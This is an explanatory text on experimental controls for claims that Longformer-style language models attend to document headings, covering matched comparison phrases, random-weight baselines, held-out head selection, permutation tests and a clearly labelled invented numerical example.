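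It is hard to find a comparison phrase at the same distance from the keyword as the heading, because the text at that distance, say 20 tokens before the keyword, may be the heading itself. The phrase can instead come from a different passage that has ordinary text at that distance. In models that read in both directions, such as Longformer, it can also come from 20 tokens after the keyword. The second option introduces a difference in direction, so using both is better than using either alone.

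The experimenter should match frequency by counting tokens, not dictionary words, because the same word can be a different token in a heading than in running text. Longformer's tokenizer treats a preceding space as part of a word. In Hugging Face's documentation, "Hello" is token 31414 at the start of a text and token 20920 after a space. Capital letters can also change the token, so "results" in a sentence and "Results" in a heading may be different tokens.

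A comparison phrase within reach of the same keyword has a mathematical advantage. If a heading token has the raw score s and a comparison token the raw score t, the ratio of their attention weights in one head is

weight of heading / weight of comparison = e^(s − t)

The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio, so the ratio does not change when an attention sink receives more attention or a third word receives less, although either would change the heading's weight.

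The ratio can still rise if attention merely becomes sharper. If s is 1 and t is 0.5, multiplying all raw scores by 1.2 widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.6 and raises the ratio by 10.5%. If both scores start at 1, the ratio stays at 1. Comparison phrases should therefore also receive about as much attention as headings do in the plain models. The experimenter needs to choose these phrases using different papers from the ones in the final measurement, because a phrase that scored high partly by luck will tend to score lower next time.

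### Choosing heads and layers on separate papers

The same rule applies to heads, since the highest-scoring of 144 probably owe part of their rank to luck.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) is named after a well-known case of this mistake. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, it found some whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues reproduced the effect with a BERT model whose weights were random. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether components of its vectors in each layer correlated with sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the usual 5% level, as some would be by chance, and the researchers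 did not expect them to remain significant after correction.

The experimenter can set a rule in advance for choosing which attention heads to compare, such as "the five heads that give headings the most weight relative to matched phrases". Heads in the same position in the two models may have different roles, so the experimenter should apply the rule to each model separately. The experimenter should choose the heads using one set of papers and measure them on another. Also reporting the average over all heads shows how much the result depends on the selection.

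### Baselines with random weights

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so any pattern it shows comes from the architecture, the input or the measurement method. In another test of their image methods, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, starting from the output and working back one layer at a time. Gradient maps changed, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned. Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, no matter how many layers were random. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several groups of layers were randomized, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. The surviving outlines resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that needs no training.

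A method's result on this test depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, where only one object determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a network with random weights. A heading study could use passages that contain both a real heading and a short line that only looks like one.

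Language models with random weights can also produce convincing results. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. The models they studied had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models.

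A more specific measure did show a difference. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while most features in random models remained tied to one token or a few. A trained model may therefore have learned something that another measure would detect, even if its average score is similar to a random model's.

Heap and colleagues randomized models in more than one way. One version used the weights from before training. Another replaced each trained matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and these models resembled the trained ones more closely. Untrained starting weights usually give small raw scores and nearly equal attention, so they show what the mask and the length of the text produce alone. Random weights on the scale of trained ones should give larger scores and more uneven attention, so they show how concentrated an attention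 pattern can become without learning.

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a significance test. The researcher makes B random models, applies the same analysis to each and calculates

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With B random models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 models are enough to get below 0.05, and 100 allow a value just under 0.01. One study tested probes for the sentiment of film reviews on BERT and on 100 random versions of it. The trained model's probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than the random models' probes. For parts of speech, they were significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain that information, since much of it is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through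 random layers.

This baseline is necessary for a claim about headings, but it is weak because almost any trained model will attend to text differently from a random one. A significant result therefore shows only that training changed something. Beating the random-heading models is much harder and gives more evidence about the effect of marking the headings. A hundred random models take almost no compute to make, but a p-value of 0.01 against them is still a result about a single trained model.

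### An invented example

This example uses invented figures. An experimenter trains four plain models, four with global headings and four with random global phrases. The table gives average attention weights from keywords, multiplied by 1,000. No model has global tokens during the test, and the experimenter chose the matched phrases using other papers.

| Training | Weight on headings | Weight on matched phrases | Headings relative to matched phrases |
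|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.25 |
| Global headings | 6.00 (+20%) | 4.64 (+16%) | 1.29 |
| Random global phrases | 5.85 (+17%) | 4.60 (+15%) | 1.27 |

Suppose all four models with global headings give headings more weight than any of the plain models do. The permutation test then gives a p-value of 0.03, so the 20% rise is probably not a quirk of one run. Without the other columns and the last row, this would look like good evidence that the models had learned about headings.

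Attention to headings rose by 20%, but attention to matched phrases rose by 16%, so headings gained only 3.4% relative to those phrases (1.20 / 1.16 = 1.034). The models with random global phrases show most of the same rise, and their headings gained 1.7% relative to matched phrases. Marking headings instead of other text therefore accounts for the remaining 1.7%.

Even a difference between the averages of several models of each kind may be due to chance. Suppose the four models trained with global headings have ratios of 1.25, 1.28, 1.31 and 1.33, and the four trained with random phrases have 1.23, 1.26, 1.29 and 1.31. Of the 70 ways to divide these eight numbers into two groups of four, 34 give a difference in averages at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, so the p-value is 0.49. With only one model of each kind, the experimenter could have found anything from an 8%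 advantage for global headings (1.33 against 1.23) to a 5% disadvantage (1.25 against 1.31).

If the ratios vary roughly normally between runs, the 95% confidence interval for the specific effect of marking headings runs from about −3% to +6%, so a p-value of 0.49 does not show that there is no effect. The experimenter can rule out a specific effect of 20%, but would need more runs to tell an effect of 5% from none. The experimenter can reasonably conclude that training with global tokens increases attention to headings and similar phrases, and that most of the increase does not depend on which tokens were global.

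### The claim each control permits

| Control | Rival explanation it addresses | Claim it permits if the difference remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The mask, the text length or the measurement produces the pattern | Training changed the attention |
| Test without global tokens | The mask tells the model where the headings are | The difference is in the trained weights |
| Matched phrases | The model attends more to any text with that position, frequency and length | The model favours headings over similar text |
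| Heads chosen on separate papers | The best heads ranked first by luck | The chosen heads behave the same way on new papers |
| Random-heading models | Any global tokens would have had this effect | Marking headings in particular made a difference |
| Repeated runs | The two models differ by chance | The result holds for the training method, not just for one model |

A study with ten runs per group and no random-heading models can show that a training method reliably changes attention to headings, but not that marking the headings caused the change. Comparing one random-heading model with one StructFormer is the right test of the cause, but one model of each kind is too few to generalise from. Even with all six controls, a study supports only claims about attention weights. Measuring how much headings contribute to an attention head's output requires value-weighted measures, finding out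 what the vectors contain requires probes with their own controls, and testing whether the model relies on headings requires ablation.

### What a small study can do

A researcher who has two trained models and can't afford more can still apply the first four controls in the table, because they only require running the models. The controls that use random weights or alternative choices of phrase take little enough compute to repeat a hundred times. For example, the researcher can randomly swap the labels "heading" and "matched phrase" within each pair, recalculate the difference each time, and see how often it is as large as the real one. The result would support a claim about these two models, which is worth reporting if the researcher limits the claim to them.

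When the budget covers only a few training runs, the choice of groups matters more than their number. Ponkshe and colleagues needed 16 hours per model, so three groups of four would take 192 hours, or eight days, on the same hardware. Two groups of four would take just over five days. With only two groups, it is better to leave out the plain models and compare global headings with random global phrases, since that comparison isolates the effect of the headings. The plain models are needed only to measure the general effect of global tokens.

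With three runs per group, no result can reach the 5% level in a two-sided permutation test. The experimenter can still publish all six values to give others a first estimate of how much attention varies between runs. Using smaller models and shorter training, as in Xiang's study, is another way to make more runs possible. But results may change with model size, as the gap between trained and random models did for Heap and colleagues.

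Using public models could further reduce the computing needed. Sellam and colleagues released all 25 of their BERTs, each trained for about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. Their further training on swapped pronouns added only 50,000 steps to the original two million. These BERTs accept at most 512 tokens, but Beltagy and colleagues turned RoBERTa, a close relative with a similar limit, into the first Longformer by repeating its 512 position vectors to cover 4,096 tokens. Before any further training, the converted model's error was 1.96 bits per character, close to RoBERTa's 1.85. With random position vectors, it was 10.3.

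An experimenter could convert six of the public BERTs in this way and briefly train two copies of each, one with global headings and one with random global phrases. Six pairs are just enough to reach a two-sided p-value of 0.03, and the starting weights would differ from pair to pair, unlike in repeated runs from a single published Longformer. The result would apply to adding marked headings late in training, and a model that had them from the start might behave differently.
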